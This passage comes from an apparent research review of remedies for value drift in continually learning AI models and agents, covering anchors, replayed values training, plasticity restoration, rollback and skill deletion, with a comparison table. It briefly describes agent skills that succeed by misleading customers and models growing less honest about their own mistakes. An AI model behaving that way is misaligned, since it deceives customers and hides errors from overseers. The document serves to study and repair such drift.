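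These checks measure whether a skill helps the agent finish its work, so they wouldn't stop a skill that helps by misleading a customer. A developer worried about values would have to add tests to the reserved tasks for honesty and staying within permissions. The developer should also record which skills influenced each new one. Shang and colleagues define a skill's descendants as those the agent wrote with that skill in its prompt, but this agent's prompt included every earlier skill. Taken literally, the definition would require deleting every skill it wrote after the first bad one.

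### Anchors and repeated values training

An anchor works while the model keeps learning, so the developer doesn't have to choose between keeping and discarding months of work. But it repairs drift slowly. Suppose a model has drifted to x = 1, where the developer would refuse to release it. If the developer removes the bias from the feedback and adds an anchor of 0.01, the shift shrinks by 1% per update. With an update every five hours, half of the shift remains after two weeks and a tenth after nearly seven weeks. Customers would be using the drifted model in the meantime, so an urgent problem calls for a rollback first.

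A penalty for moving away from the original model also discourages useful and harmful changes alike. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, such penalties protected refusals unevenly. The researchers applied them from the start of training, so they tested preventing drift. Reversing it may be harder or easier.

Replaying earlier values training is more specific, because the examples show which behaviour to preserve. But in Qi and colleagues' experiments, adding refusals to ordinary training data prevented less than half of the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The developer also has to store suitable examples, include them in each update, and identify every value worth protecting, since a model can keep refusing to write malware while becoming less honest about its own mistakes.

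The developer can instead let the model learn freely and give it a round of values training before each release. Shao and colleagues tried this once, on a model that had trained itself on programming puzzles. They used 1,000 pairs of answers to teach it to prefer the safer answer in each pair. On a test of 400 harmful requests, the model gave 18 fewer safe answers after self-training, and the values training recovered 13 of them. Shao and colleagues conclude that the values training was insufficient, but the remaining difference of five could easily be chance, so the test was too small to show whether the recovery was partial or full.

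They don't report whether the model lost any of its new skill during the treatment. Self-training had raised its score on one mathematics test from 64.8% to 74.4%, and a repair that undid this gain would be little better than a rollback. We also can't tell from one round whether the treatment would keep working through hundreds of releases. Rao and colleagues found that rapid recovery from misalignment mostly disappeared once they controlled for answer length, which is a reason for caution.

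A developer can also reduce the damage it has to repair by changing how the model learns. Shao and colleagues took the correct solutions that a self-training coding model had produced and trained the original model to imitate them. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with a fall to 63.5% when the model learned through reinforcement. Imitation did more than twice as much damage, although the solutions were harmless and came from the same self-training run.

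### Whether restoring plasticity weakens values

A network that learns more easily should also learn bad habits more easily. Suppose that restoring plasticity doubles the effect of every update in the drift equation. Without an anchor, the average shift after a year doubles from 1.75 to 3.5. If the developer uses replayed values training as an anchor, its effect doubles too, so the average shift still settles at b/λ = 0.1, but sooner. The random variation around that level grows from 0.07 to 0.10. Under these simplified assumptions, greater plasticity is dangerous mainly when the model's updates include no values training.

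Plasticity also helps with repair, because a rigid model whose values have drifted would be hard to correct by further training. Rollback would then be the main remedy. A developer could therefore restore a model's plasticity just before values training, when the developer controls the data, and avoid restoring it just before the model learns from customers.

The methods for restoring plasticity may damage values. Continual backpropagation replaces units that have contributed little recently, so it could replace a unit that matters only for harmful requests. Suppose one unit outputs 0.1 on every request, while another outputs 5 on one harmful request in 1,000 and zero otherwise. If their outgoing weights are the same size, the second unit's average contribution is a twentieth of the first's, and the algorithm would replace it first. Real refusals probably depend on many units, though, and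 a developer could protect them by including harmful requests when calculating each unit's contribution. Weight decay carries a similar risk because it gradually shrinks any weights that current training doesn't maintain.

Other evidence suggests that keeping a model able to learn could also help keep its values stable. Springer and colleagues found that heavily pre-trained models were more fragile, so that almost any change to their weights did more damage. If refusals are fragile in the same way, a model could be bad at learning new work and still lose its values easily.

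Han, Bordt and colleagues came closest to testing the question, because one of their 12 fine-tuning tasks was safety training. Models pre-trained with more weight decay learned this task better too. That is encouraging for repair, but it doesn't show how easily the same models would lose that training. Neither Dohare and colleagues nor Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured values. A direct test would be to give models with different amounts of plasticity the same safety training, then train them all on harmless work and compare how many refusals each one lost.

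### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it restores or protects | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Ability to learn | Units with little recent use, possibly including some needed for refusals | Strong in small networks (Dohare and colleagues) |
| Shrink-and-perturb | Ability to learn | Some old knowledge, and careful tuning | Good but uneven in small networks (Dohare and colleagues) |
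| More weight decay in pre-training | Ability to learn | Sometimes a slightly higher prediction error | Models up to 4 billion weights, one round of fine-tuning (Han, Bordt and colleagues) |
| Resetting the last layers | Ability to learn, if the damage is there | Whatever those layers had learned | Helped reinforcement learning agents, but resetting the output layer was not enough on ImageNet |
| Resetting all weights | Full ability to learn | All knowledge | Poor results in a language model (*FIRE*) |
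| Rollback to a tested checkpoint | The tested weights, exactly | All later learning | Certain for the weights, but notes and generated data remain |
| Discarding an adapter | The original weights, exactly | Everything in the adapter | Certain if nobody has merged the adapter |
| Deleting all memories | The agent's original behaviour, if nothing else changed | All saved experience | Follows from fixed weights; would cost one agent 7 of the 30 problems it solved (Shao and colleagues) |
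| Deleting bad skills and their descendants | Part of the lost performance | Some useful skills, and detailed records | Recovered 6.7 of 12.3 points; values not tested (Shang and colleagues) |
| Penalty for moving away from the original | Slows drift | Some new learning | Mixed results over four datasets |
| Replaying values training | Slows drift in the behaviour it covers | Stored examples and extra training | Partial protection in one round of training |
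| Values training before each release | Some lost refusals | Extra training, with an unknown effect on new skills | One small test recovered 13 of 18 safe answers (Shao and colleagues) |
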